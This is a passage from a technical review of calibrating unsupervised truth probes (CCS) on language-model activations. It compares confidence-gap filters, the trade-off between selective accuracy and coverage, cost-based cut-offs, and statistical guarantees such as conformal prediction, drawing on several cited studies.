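An output of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right, because σ only guarantees a number between 0 and 1. Schouten and Bloem note that the length of θ doesn't matter for accuracy, but it largely determines how extreme the outputs are.

Suppose the "Yes" half of a pair has a dot product of 1.39 with θ and the "No" half has −1.39, which gives outputs of 0.8 and 0.2. Doubling the length of θ changes the dot products to 2.77 and −2.77 and the outputs to 0.94 and 0.06. The answer is yes in both cases. If 80% of the answers to pairs like this one are right, the first probe is calibrated and the second is overconfident.

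Training favours the second probe, whose outputs have a loss of 0.06² = 0.0036, compared with 0.2² = 0.04 for the first. The confidence loss reaches zero only when the activations lie infinitely far from zero along θ. Pairs whose halves lie on the same side of zero favour a shorter θ, because a longer one drives both outputs to the same extreme and the consistency loss towards 1. The final length therefore depends on how common such pairs are and on when training stops, not on how many answers are right, which the loss doesn't measure.

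*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses 4,000 labelled examples to train linear probes on the activations of language models that grade other models' answers. One of its two losses is (y − p)², where y is the label, 0 or 1, and p is the probe's output. For a group of similar examples, the average loss is lowest when the output equals the fraction labelled 1. If that fraction is 80%, an output of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.16 and an output of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.18. The CCS loss, which doesn't use labels, is lower for outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 than for 0.8 and 0.2, even if the answer is wrong.

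The length of θ can also affect a filter. If every pair's halves were exactly opposite, a longer θ would widen the gaps without changing their order. But take one pair with halves at 1 and −1 and another with halves at 3 and 0:

| Length of θ | Gap for halves at 1 and −1 | Gap for halves at 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Original | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Doubled | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The probe answers yes to both questions whatever the length of θ, but the length changes which answer gets the higher confidence. Ranking answers by the gap therefore depends partly on training settings. Ranking them by the distance before σ is applied avoids this problem, because a longer θ multiplies every distance by the same factor and so keeps their order.

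Fry and colleagues found a case where the more confident-looking of two probes was much less accurate. They trained CCS on the last layer of UnifiedQA's encoder and of its decoder, using BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages. The encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, but it was right on 52% of the questions. The decoder probe was right on 98%, though its outputs clustered around 0.5. The encoder's activations did contain information about the answers, since a supervised probe on them was 89% accurate and their top principal component was 78% accurate. So CCS had found a direction in those activations that gave confident outputs but had little to do with the answers.

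This supports their advice not to treat the outputs as probabilities. But the example compares two probes, so the gap may still rank a single probe's answers well. The example does show that more confident outputs are not a good reason to choose one layer's probe over another's.

### Attempts to calibrate CCS

Burns and colleagues listed calibration as a possible improvement when they introduced CCS. Tao, McCann and Calero Forero tried three ways to calibrate CCS in another 2023 Stanford student project, *Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*. They used DeBERTa on IMDB film reviews and BoolQ.

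Two of the methods adjust a finished probe and need labels. Platt scaling replaces each averaged probability with

p′ = σ(α·p̃ + β)

and chooses α and β to fit the labels. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases.

The third method needs no labels. It trains the probe with dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs to zero. The students ran each example through the probe several times with different inputs removed, measured the variance of the outputs, and added that variance to the loss. They expected this "dropout loss" to discourage sudden jumps to 0 or 1. They tried it alongside the confidence loss and in place of it, and also tried dropout without the extra loss.

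They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability of yes and the right answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (p̃(qᵢ) − oᵢ)²

Lower is better, and always outputting 0.5 scores 0.25. The figures are averages over 13 prompts for IMDB and 10 for BoolQ:

| Method | Labels | IMDB accuracy | IMDB Brier | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ Brier |
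|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | no | 86.1% | 0.107 | 65.8% | 0.259 |
| CCS with dropout | no | 86.1% | 0.103 | 65.7% | 0.243 |
| Dropout loss instead of confidence loss | no | 87.5% | 0.095 | 65.7% | 0.260 |
| CCS with Platt scaling | yes | 87.3% | 0.089 | 68.6% | 0.198 |
| CCS with isotonic regression | yes | 72.1% | 0.155 | 66.2% | 0.225 |
| Supervised probe | yes | 93.0% | 0.055 | 80.5% | 0.139 |

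On BoolQ, ordinary CCS answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly but scored worse than a probe that always outputs 0.5, because its confident mistakes hurt the score more than its correct answers helped. Giving every answer a 66% chance of being right would have scored better, at 0.225.

Platt scaling helped most. It also raised accuracy on BoolQ by 2.8 points, because β moves the boundary between yes and no, which changed some answers. If the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.6, a question with p̃ = 0.55 changes from yes to no. The move can also change how answers rank by confidence. An answer with p̃ = 0.8 is further than one with p̃ = 0.3 from a boundary of 0.5, but nearer to a boundary of 0.6. Calibrating the probability of yes can therefore change which answers a filter accepts, unlike an adjustment that keeps the confidence scores in the same order.

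The students suggest that isotonic regression did badly on IMDB because it overfits easily and because the relationship between predicted and actual probabilities was S-shaped there. The orientation problem is another possible cause. Platt scaling can correct a reversed probe by choosing a negative α, but isotonic regression can't, because it fits a function that never decreases. The best it can do with a reversed probe is output about 0.5 for everything. If the probe had been reversed on 5 of the 13 prompts, accuracy would have averaged about 73% and the Brier score about 0.151, close to the reported figures. This explanation is only a guess from the arithmetic.

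Among the methods that use no labels, replacing the confidence loss with the dropout loss improved both measures on IMDB but neither on BoolQ. Dropout alone did about as well on IMDB and better on BoolQ, so the dropout loss may not have caused the gains.

The students also showed that the outputs depend heavily on the confidence loss. With the usual loss, most outputs were close to 0 or 1. When the students weakened it by raising it to the sixth power, the outputs became less extreme, and when they removed it, the outputs clustered around 0.5.

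Calibration fitted on one dataset didn't work on the other. Platt scaling fitted on IMDB barely changed the Brier score on BoolQ, from 0.195 to 0.194. Platt scaling fitted on BoolQ worsened the Brier score on IMDB from 0.113 to 0.192 and lowered accuracy from 87% to 72%. This undermines the most attractive plan, which is to calibrate the probe on questions with known answers and then use it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

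Supervised probes have a milder form of the same problem. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes trained with labels on GPT-J's activations were well calibrated on new questions from the same datasets. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on other tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. They sorted the predictions into ten equal groups and compared confidence with accuracy in each. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some probes separate right answers from wrong ones but made their calibration worse, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. A probe with Platt scaling did best overall.

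Filtering doesn't calibrate the answers that remain. Byun and Baker plotted the calibration of the model's own outputs before and after filtering by the gap and saw no notable improvement. They concluded that such filters can pick out a reliable group of answers but can't reliably estimate how likely any single answer is to be right.

### What agreement with the model adds

Checking whether the model gives the same answer as the probe adds evidence from outside the probe. If each is right on 80% of two-choice questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and 0.64/0.68 = 94% of those shared answers are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and accuracy stays at 80%. Real cases should fall in between, because the model's answer and the probe's come from the same network.

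Byun and Baker read through sentiment questions and noticed that the two often disagreed on ambiguous reviews, such as those with mixed feelings. Disagreement can therefore indicate a hard question. Liu and colleagues similarly found that, for supervised probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was uncertain. Confident disagreements were rare on two of the three datasets.

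When the probe and the model's output disagree, either one may be wrong. On BoolQ and on a set of science questions, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues also averaged the two probabilities, with weights chosen on 500 labelled questions. This average beat the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on the science questions, it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%, so the model's output contained some information the linear probe had missed.

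Requiring the probe to agree with the model discards every answer on which the probe corrects the model, and those corrections are the main reason to use a probe. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowd workers, GPT-J's own answers were 50.4% accurate and the probe's were 71.0%. The probe must have been right and the model wrong on at least 71.0 − 50.4 = 20.6% of the claims. Requiring agreement would discard all of these answers, which make up at least 29% of the probe's correct answers.

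Model agreement has only two values, so there is no cut-off to adjust. Byun and Baker therefore also combined it with the other scores, for example by accepting an answer only if the gap is large enough and the model agrees.

### What disagreement among seeds adds

Seed agreement takes little extra compute, because the standard CCS procedure already trains ten probes and discards nine. It can reveal uncertainty that a single probe's output doesn't show. Suppose five probes all give one question an averaged probability of 0.5, and give another 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 for both questions, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.36 for the second.

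Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, developed this idea for probes trained with labels. Their method computes a distribution over the probes that could explain the labelled examples, and separates two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from fuzziness in the concept, as when people disagree about whether an olive is a fruit. The other comes from a lack of examples. Someone told that an olive in a martini glass is a "blicket" can't know whether an olive on a tree is one too.

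The method gave a 57% probability that an olive is a fruit and a 91% probability that an olive on a tree is a blicket. The measure of the probe's knowledge was 2.3 for the fruit question and only 0.49 for the blicket question, even though the blicket probability was further from 50%. A probability alone would not have shown that difference in knowledge.

This gives some reason to use disagreement between CCS probes as a score, but the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues tested their method mainly on images, and their distribution narrows with more labelled examples. CCS probes differ only in where training starts, so the spread between them reflects how many solutions the loss allows, and more data won't necessarily narrow it. When some seeds find one feature and others find another, as in the experiment with Alice's implied opinions, the probes disagree on exactly the questions where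 the two features differ.

Retraining a probe with different seeds can't reveal errors that all the runs share. For example, Fry and colleagues found that CCS directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for UnifiedQA's encoder on RTE, but CCS was only 52% accurate.

### Two meanings of 0.5

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that an output of 0.5 may mean that the model has no information favouring either answer, or that it has the information but the probe can't detect it. One of their examples is the false statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. A person can label this statement by checking a map, but if Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, the model has no information about the city for a probe to detect.

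An averaged probability of 0.5 can also come from contradictory outputs such as (0.9, 0.9), and s detects that contradiction. But s can't separate the two cases that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe, because the outputs may be (0.5, 0.5) in both.

A filter on the gap discards the answer whether the model is uncertain or the probe is weak. In the first case it loses what would have been a guess, but in the second it loses a question that a better probe could have answered. The decoder probe that Fry and colleagues trained on BoolQ is an extreme example, because a fixed cut-off well away from 0.5 would have discarded most of its answers, nearly all of them correct.

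Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for calibrated scores and for probes with a third answer for statements that the model can't classify as true or false. Calibration alone wouldn't ensure that the scores separate true statements from false ones, since a probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if half the statements are true.

If some similar questions have trustworthy labels, a supervised probe on the same activations can help explain why the CCS probe outputs 0.5. If the supervised probe is accurate on those questions, the activations contain the information and the CCS probe fails to extract it. If the supervised probe also does no better than guessing, the model probably lacks the information at that layer, though it might store it in a form that no linear probe can read.

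## Choosing a cut-off and counting the answers lost

Filtering a CCS probe's answers by the gap between its two outputs can leave a very accurate set, but it can also discard far more right answers than wrong ones. Byun and Baker measured this trade-off in the 2023 student project that defined the gap score. On film reviews, the answers their filter kept were 99% accurate, but it discarded 71% of the probe's answers, and more than four-fifths of those were right.

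### How much each filter keeps

Byun and Baker used RoBERTa-large-MNLI, a version of the language model RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. They phrased it in 13 ways for IMDB film reviews and 11 for Amazon product reviews, with 1,000 examples of each phrasing. They trained CCS on the model's last layer, using 60% of these examples and others from two topic-classification datasets, then scored the filters on 4,000 labelled examples.

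Seven filters were tested on the probe's answers. One accepted every answer. The others required the larger of the probe's two outputs to be high, the gap between those outputs to be wide, the model to give the same answer, or a combination of these. One combination used the gap between the model's own scores for the two answers instead of the gap between the probe's outputs. Three baselines used the model's own answers instead of the probe's. One filtered them by the larger of the model's two scores, one by the gap between those scores, and one accepted them all.

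For each filter with a cut-off, Byun and Baker tried 100 evenly spaced values and recorded the highest coverage that kept selective accuracy at 90%, 95% or 99%:

| Filter | IMDB, 90% | IMDB, 95% | IMDB, 99% | Amazon, 90% | Amazon, 95% | Amazon, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's larger score (baseline) | 59.1% | 27.4% | 2.6% | 19.1% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Model's gap (baseline) | 77.1% | 36.9% | 7.6% | 50.2% | 31.8% | 10.0% |
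| Probe's larger output | 89.7% | 69.1% | 24.9% | 96.5% | 68.5% | 4.2% |
| Probe's gap | 92.1% | 62.8% | 29.0% | 96.9% | 80.2% | 39.1% |
| Agreement | 89.0% | not reached | not reached | 82.4% | not reached | not reached |
| Probe's larger output and agreement | 88.9% | 64.5% | 24.5% | 82.4% | 67.6% | 3.9% |
| Probe's gap and agreement | 89.0% | 69.9% | 28.9% | 82.4% | 73.8% | 37.7% |
| Model's gap and agreement | 89.0% | 36.8% | 7.6% | 82.4% | 37.6% | 10.0% |

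With no filter, the probe was right on 87.5% of the IMDB questions and 88.9% of the Amazon ones, compared with 83.5% and 79.4% for the model's own answers.

At 99% accuracy, filtering by the probe's gap kept nearly four times as many answers as the best baseline on both datasets. It had the highest coverage in every column except IMDB at 95%, where three other filters kept more answers.

The larger output did almost as well as the gap in some columns, but on Amazon its coverage fell from 68.5% at 95% accuracy to 4.2% at 99%. This may be because the larger output ranks contradictory pairs too high. The cut-offs may also have been too widely spaced. CCS outputs tend to bunch near 0 and 1, so two neighbouring cut-offs could accept very different numbers of answers, and the best one could lie between them.

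### Right answers discarded

Coverage doesn't show how many of the discarded answers were right. The next table converts the results for the probe's gap into counts per 1,000 questions, assuming that the accepted answers only just meet each target:

| Dataset and target | Kept | Wrong answers kept | Right answers discarded | Wrong answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, no filter | 1,000 | 125 | 0 | 0 |
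| IMDB, 90% | 921 | 92 | 46 | 33 |
| IMDB, 95% | 628 | 31 | 278 | 94 |
| IMDB, 99% | 290 | 3 | 588 | 122 |
| Amazon, no filter | 1,000 | 111 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon, 90% | 969 | 97 | 17 | 14 |
| Amazon, 95% | 802 | 40 | 127 | 71 |
| Amazon, 99% | 391 | 4 | 502 | 107 |

On IMDB, the probe gets 875 of 1,000 questions right. The 99% filter removes 122 wrong answers but also discards 588 right ones, leaving 287 right answers.

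Each further gain in accuracy discards more right answers for every wrong one. Reaching 90% accuracy on IMDB means discarding 1.4 right answers for every wrong one. Going from 90% to 95% discards another 232 right answers and 61 wrong ones, or 3.8 to 1. Going from 95% to 99% discards another 310 right answers and 28 wrong ones, or 11 to 1. This is still better than discarding at random from the answers kept at 95%, which would lose 19 right answers for every wrong one.

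Keeping only the probe answers that match the model's is a less efficient way to reach 90% than filtering by the gap. The probe and the model disagree on 110 of 1,000 IMDB questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The probe gets 40 more questions right overall, so it must be right on 75 of the 110 and the model on 35. The agreement filter therefore discards 75 right answers to remove 35 wrong ones, while filtering by the gap discards 46 right answers to remove 33 wrong ones.

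Agreement is more useful at 95%. Combining it with the gap raises coverage on IMDB from 62.8% to 69.9%, which keeps about 67 more right answers per 1,000. Agreement probably allows a lower cut-off on the gap by removing some confident mistakes.

### Comparison with a perfect filter

Even a perfect filter has to discard something to reach 99%. It would keep every right answer and then add wrong ones until accuracy fell to the target. If a is the accuracy before filtering and T is the target, with T at least as high as a, then

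coverage of a perfect filter = a / T

This is the perfect-ranking formula that Rabanser and Papernot use, solved for coverage. For the probe on IMDB, a perfect ranking would keep 0.875/0.99 = 88% of answers at the 99% target, 92% at 95% and 97% at 90%. The gap filter kept 29%, 63% and 92%, so it was close to perfect at the 90% target but kept only a third of what was possible at 99%. On Amazon, it kept 39% of answers at the 99% target, compared with a possible 90%.

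No real score could match this benchmark if some questions are ambiguous. Suppose the probe is always right on the 75% of reviews that are clear and right half the time on the 25% that are ambiguous because they express mixed feelings. Its overall accuracy is again 87.5%. A filter that identified every ambiguous review, but not which of them the probe had answered correctly, could accept all the clear reviews and only a few ambiguous ones before accuracy fell below 99%. Its coverage would be about 77% instead of 88%. Ambiguity of this kind would therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall, and poor ranking would explain most of it.

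Rabanser and Papernot found that averaging five separately trained image classifiers brought filters closer to the perfect ranking. Averaging several CCS probes might also be worth trying, although probes trained on the same activations can differ less than separately trained networks.

### Better answers or better ranking

The probe's answers were more accurate than the model's before filtering, so a filter on them had fewer mistakes to remove. Similar comparisons have gone wrong because of such differences in starting accuracy. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that training language models to abstain seems to help mostly by improving their answers rather than their choice of when to abstain.

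Byun and Baker judged that a moderately higher starting accuracy couldn't explain such large gains, especially at the 99% target. The perfect-filter formula supports their judgment. At the 99% target on IMDB, the higher starting accuracy raises a perfect filter's coverage only from 84% to 88%. Filtering the probe's answers by its gap kept 33% as many as a perfect filter would, while filtering the model's answers by its gap kept 9% as many.

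The last two rows of the coverage table give a more direct test. Both filters accept an answer only when the probe and the model agree, so they start with the same questions, answers and accuracy, and differ only in the score that ranks those answers. At 99%, ranking by the probe's gap kept 28.9% of the IMDB questions and 37.7% of the Amazon ones, while ranking by the model's gap kept 7.6% and 10.0%. The probe's gap was therefore a much better score in this experiment, and starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

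The model's scores may have been at a disadvantage, though. The prompts used different answer words, such as "bad" and "good" or "No" and "Yes", and a model's raw scores for different words may not be on the same scale. A single cut-off for all the prompts could then work badly even if the scores ranked the answers to each prompt well.

Poor prompts also account for much of the probe's lead in accuracy. When the prompt was "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?", the model was right on 69.5% of the reviews and the probe on 82.0%. With the best IMDB prompt, the model was right on 90.3% and the probe on 91.3%. With the best Amazon prompt, the model was right on 94.3% and the probe on 92.5%. Someone who chose a good prompt and set the cut-off for that prompt alone might gain less from the probe.

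### Why the probe's gap might work

Besides starting accuracy, Byun and Baker suggest two reasons for the result. One is that the probe and the model draw on partly independent information, so their agreement is informative. That could explain why agreement helped on IMDB at 95%. But at 99%, the gap did slightly better without agreement, so agreement can't explain its lead there.

The other suggestion is that CCS works like a mild form of fine-tuning. The model was not trained to answer questions about reviews, but CCS fits a new final layer to unlabelled examples of that task. Byun and Baker propose adding a fine-tuned model as a baseline. Without that baseline, the experiment shows that the probe's gap is a better score than an unadapted model's raw outputs, but not that CCS is a good way to build a filter when some labels are available.

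Filtering by the gap didn't improve calibration. This didn't surprise Byun and Baker, because they hadn't designed their method to improve calibration and CCS training rewards confident outputs.

### How far the result extends

Byun and Baker chose each cut-off on the same labelled examples that they used to score it. Taking the best of 100 cut-offs favours those that did well on these examples by chance, and chance can matter most at the strictest target. For one dataset of 4,000 reviews, 29.0% coverage is 1,160 accepted answers, of which at most 11 can be wrong. A few more mistakes made with high confidence could force a much higher cut-off. The baselines had the same advantage, so this weakens the coverage figures more than the comparison.

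Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, avoided the problem by choosing cut-offs on 4,784 support tickets and scoring each choice once on 9,567 others. In 14 of 16 tests with different costs, the chosen cut-offs did better on the new tickets than either accepting or discarding everything, and in one they did slightly worse.

Strict error-rate targets can be harder to meet. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) also set cut-offs on separate data. When an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to biomedical questions were filtered by the uncertainty of its outputs, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the strict targets. Adding a probe trained with labels to predict whether the answers were correct brought the error rate closer to those targets.

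The experiment also covers only one fairly small model, one layer and one kind of task. Sentiment is an easy case for CCS because it is often the most prominent feature of a review. On questions where another feature is more prominent, a wide gap may mean only that the probe has detected that feature clearly.

*Does It Know?* extends CCS with a third answer, "uncertain", and still trains the probe without labels. Discarding the answers marked as uncertain improved accuracy across several models and tasks. The paper also introduces a dataset of true and altered facts from dated news articles. A model should not have learned facts reported after its training data ends, so they can be used to test whether a probe marks answers as uncertain when it should.

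### Choosing a cut-off by cost

A target such as 99% is arbitrary unless it reflects what mistakes cost. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, no answer costs d, and a wrong answer costs w. If an answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. This is no more than the cost of discarding it when

p ≥ 1 − d/w

In Gupta's example, a help desk sorts support tickets automatically. Sending a ticket to the wrong team is five times as bad as sending it to a person, so the break-even probability is 1 − 1/5 = 80%.

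The same rule applies to exams that deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose telling language models the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, this threshold is 75%. A blank then scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 4 points less, so d/w is ¼.

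For yes-no questions, filtering can't help if a wrong answer is less than twice as bad as no answer. The break-even probability is then below 50%, and anyone who knows that an answer is less than 50% likely to be right can give the opposite one. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces this result to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 and proves a version of it for classifiers that must learn from examples.

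The rule doesn't require full calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the break-even probability is 80%, it doesn't matter whether an answer has an 88% or a 96% chance of being right. A user only needs to find the score at which the chance of being right crosses the break-even probability.

With uncalibrated scores, that point can be far from the break-even probability itself. Gupta's results for a simple word-based classifier show this:

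| Cut-off | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Average cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

A cut-off of 0.60 costs the least per ticket. Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.60 discards 10.5% of the tickets, and the classifier was right on about 73% of those, which is below the break-even point of 80%. Raising it to 0.70 discards another 10.4%, but these were worth keeping because the classifier was right on about 85% of them. A user who trusted the scores and set the cut-off at 0.80 would have paid 18% more per ticket than at 0.60.

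The same calculation works for Byun and Baker's IMDB results. The cut-offs for 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy divide 1,000 answers into four groups. The group with the narrowest gaps contains 79 answers, of which about 58% are right. The next three groups, in order of widening gaps, contain 293 answers (about 79% right), 338 (about 92%) and 290 (about 99%). If a bad outcome is scored as a loss, and giving no answer is a loss of 1, discarding the first group reduces the total loss when a wrong answer is a loss of more than about 2.4. Discarding the second group as well reduces it further when that figure is above about 4.8, and discarding the third does so above about 12.

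The total costs per 1,000 questions show how the best choice changes:

| Cost of a wrong answer | No filter | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 263 | 434 | 716 |
| 4 | 500 | 447 | 496 | 722 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 999 | 682 | 740 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 1,919 | 992 | 770 |

Insisting on 99% accuracy is therefore the best of these options only when a wrong answer is at least 12 times as bad as no answer. When it is only 4 times as bad, the 99% filter is worse than no filter. The exact ratios apply only to this probe and these reviews, and a cut-off between those in the table could be better still.

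Sometimes the best choice is to discard every answer. Gupta also asked four language models to sort the tickets, with and without worked examples. He used labelled tickets to convert the models' stated confidence into probabilities, then applied the 80% rule. In seven of the eight set-ups, no ticket qualified. In the eighth, 19 of 1,000 did, and the model had sorted all 19 correctly. With worked examples, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 and was right on 45.9% of them, so no cut-off could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The models saw only the category names and at most three examples of each, so the test is weak evidence of how well they could do with proper instructions.

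### What to do with discarded questions

The cost of giving no answer depends on what happens next, which Byun and Baker leave open. In Gupta's example, each discarded ticket goes to a person, and the cost of 1 represents that person's work. His calculation assumes that people always choose the right team, so in practice discarding a ticket would cost somewhat more.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns identifying molecules from laboratory measurements, suggests keeping a rejected prediction as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to examine. The same approach makes sense for the IMDB reviews, where 83% of the answers that the 99% filter discarded were right. A user could record the discarded answers as provisional and check the most important ones first.

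Another option is to try the discarded questions again. Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, tested this with a small model that answers questions about a passage. They rephrased each discarded question ten ways and combined the answers. They also trained a second model to re-examine the first model's ten most likely answers. In a third approach, they showed a person several candidate answers to choose from.

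A second attempt at the discarded questions is worthwhile only if it produces fewer errors than lowering the cut-off to answer the same number of questions. At one cut-off, Varshney and Baral's model answered 69.9% of the questions with an error rate of 21.9%. Using a second model to re-examine the discarded questions raised coverage to 80.9% and the error rate to 24.8%. Lowering the cut-off to reach the same coverage would have given an error rate of 25.8%, so the second model's advantage was only about one percentage point.

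Rephrasing is the easiest of these approaches to adapt to a CCS probe. Showing a person both possible answers adds nothing when the question is yes-no. But the probe's accuracy on IMDB ranged from 79.8% to 91.5% depending on the prompt, which suggests that some questions discarded under one wording might get a clearer answer under another. However, each retry gives the probe another chance to be confidently wrong, so the cut-off should be set for the whole procedure, including retries.

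## Setting a cut-off that holds on new questions

Byun and Baker measured their 99% accuracy on the same labelled reviews they used to choose their cut-off. To guarantee a similar accuracy on new questions, a user needs enough labelled questions of the same kind, and a strict target can require a thousand or more. An unsupervised probe's main advantage is that it needs no labels, so it loses much of that advantage when its filter has to meet a set error rate.

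### Coverage needs no labels, but accuracy does

To accept 29% of new questions, a user can rank the confidence scores of 999 unlabelled questions and set the cut-off at the 290th highest. A new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places in that ranking, so it has a 29% chance of landing in the top 290. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* to control how often a language model answers.

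A probe's scores alone can't determine which cut-off will give a chosen accuracy. If a probe's accepted answers are 99% right, reversing its orientation makes only 1% of them right, but the gap between its two outputs stays the same for every question. A method that uses only the gaps must therefore choose the same cut-off in both cases. Even when the orientation is known, a probe that follows Alice's opinion can produce the same scores whether Alice is right 99% of the time or 60%.

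### How many labelled questions it takes

Suppose the user fixes the cut-off before looking at any labels. If a share b of accepted answers is wrong in the long run, the chance of finding no errors among m accepted answers is

(1 − b)^m

For b = 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at m = 299. So if 299 accepted answers contain no errors, the user can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At 29% coverage, getting 299 accepted answers takes about 1,030 labelled questions. If people write the labels on request, the user can run the filter first and have them label only the 299 answers it accepts.

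Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the general version of this bound, which allows for some errors. If k of the m accepted answers are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is the b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, here 5%. Each error raises the number of answers needed to show that the rate is below 1%:

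| Wrong answers found | Accepted answers needed | Labelled questions at 29% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 1,030 |
| 1 | 473 | about 1,630 |
| 2 | 628 | about 2,170 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 3,620 |

The filter's true error rate also has to be well below the target for the filter to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance that 299 accepted answers contain no errors is only 22%, and it rises to 74% if the rate is 0.1%.

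By this standard, 4,000 labelled reviews are not enough to certify Byun and Baker's filter at 99% accuracy. With 11 errors among the 1,160 accepted answers, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.6%. It would fall below 1% only if no more than 5 of those answers were wrong.

### Why trying many cut-offs breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that the user chose the cut-off without using the labels. Suppose the user instead tests 20 cut-offs against the labels, and all 20 have a true error rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Real cut-offs accept many of the same answers, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

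The simplest fix is to choose the cut-off on one set of labelled questions and test it once on another. If the cut-off fails, trying a second one on the same test set means using that set to choose the cut-off, so the result may overstate how well it works on new questions.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to test several cut-offs on the same labels. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of cut-offs to keep the total chance of a false pass below δ. The other method tests the cut-offs in an order chosen beforehand and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction because a false pass can only happen if the first bad cut-off in that order passes, which has at most a 5% chance.

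For a filter, it is natural to test cut-offs from strictest to loosest. The first cut-off must accept at least 299 answers, because with fewer it can't pass even if it makes no errors. The user can find such a cut-off from the scores alone. However, a single mistake among the 299 most confident answers ends the search at once. Starting from several cut-offs reduces that risk but requires dividing δ among them.

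Geifman and El-Yaniv instead narrow down the cut-off by repeated halving, as one looks up a word in a dictionary. With m labelled examples, this takes about log₂ m tests, so they divide δ by that number. The table shows the fewest labels that could certify an error rate below 1%, assuming no errors among the accepted answers:

| Method | δ for each test | Accepted answers needed | Labelled questions at 29% coverage |
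|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, or strictest first | 5% | 299 | about 1,030 |
| Repeated halving (11 tests) | 0.45% | 537 | about 1,850 |
| Bonferroni with 100 cut-offs | 0.05% | 757 | about 2,610 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network was 93.5% accurate without a filter. They used about 5,000 labelled images to choose cut-offs, with δ = 0.1%, and another 5,000 to check them. With a target error rate of 1%, the filter accepted 78.6% of the new images, and the network got 0.92% of those wrong. The error rate on new images stayed below the bound for all six targets they tried. The separate check matters because their proof sketch treats each cut-off as fixed, although the search picks later ones using results on the same labels.

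The procedure can't make up for a poor ranking. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites Kotte's result that any method making no assumptions about the data must discard at least as many answers as the perfect filter described earlier. For the image classifier, that minimum is 5.5%, but the procedure discarded 21%.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single answer, and uses labelled examples to make the sets contain the right label at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a yes-no probe, it works like this:

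1. Take the probe's probability for each label, which is p̃ for yes and 1 − p̃ for no.
2. Give each label a score of 1 minus its probability, so that a high score means the probe considers the label unlikely.
3. Calculate the score of the right label for each of n labelled calibration questions. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and call the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, q̂. Here α is the share of sets that may miss the right label.
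4. For each new question, include every label whose score is at most q̂.

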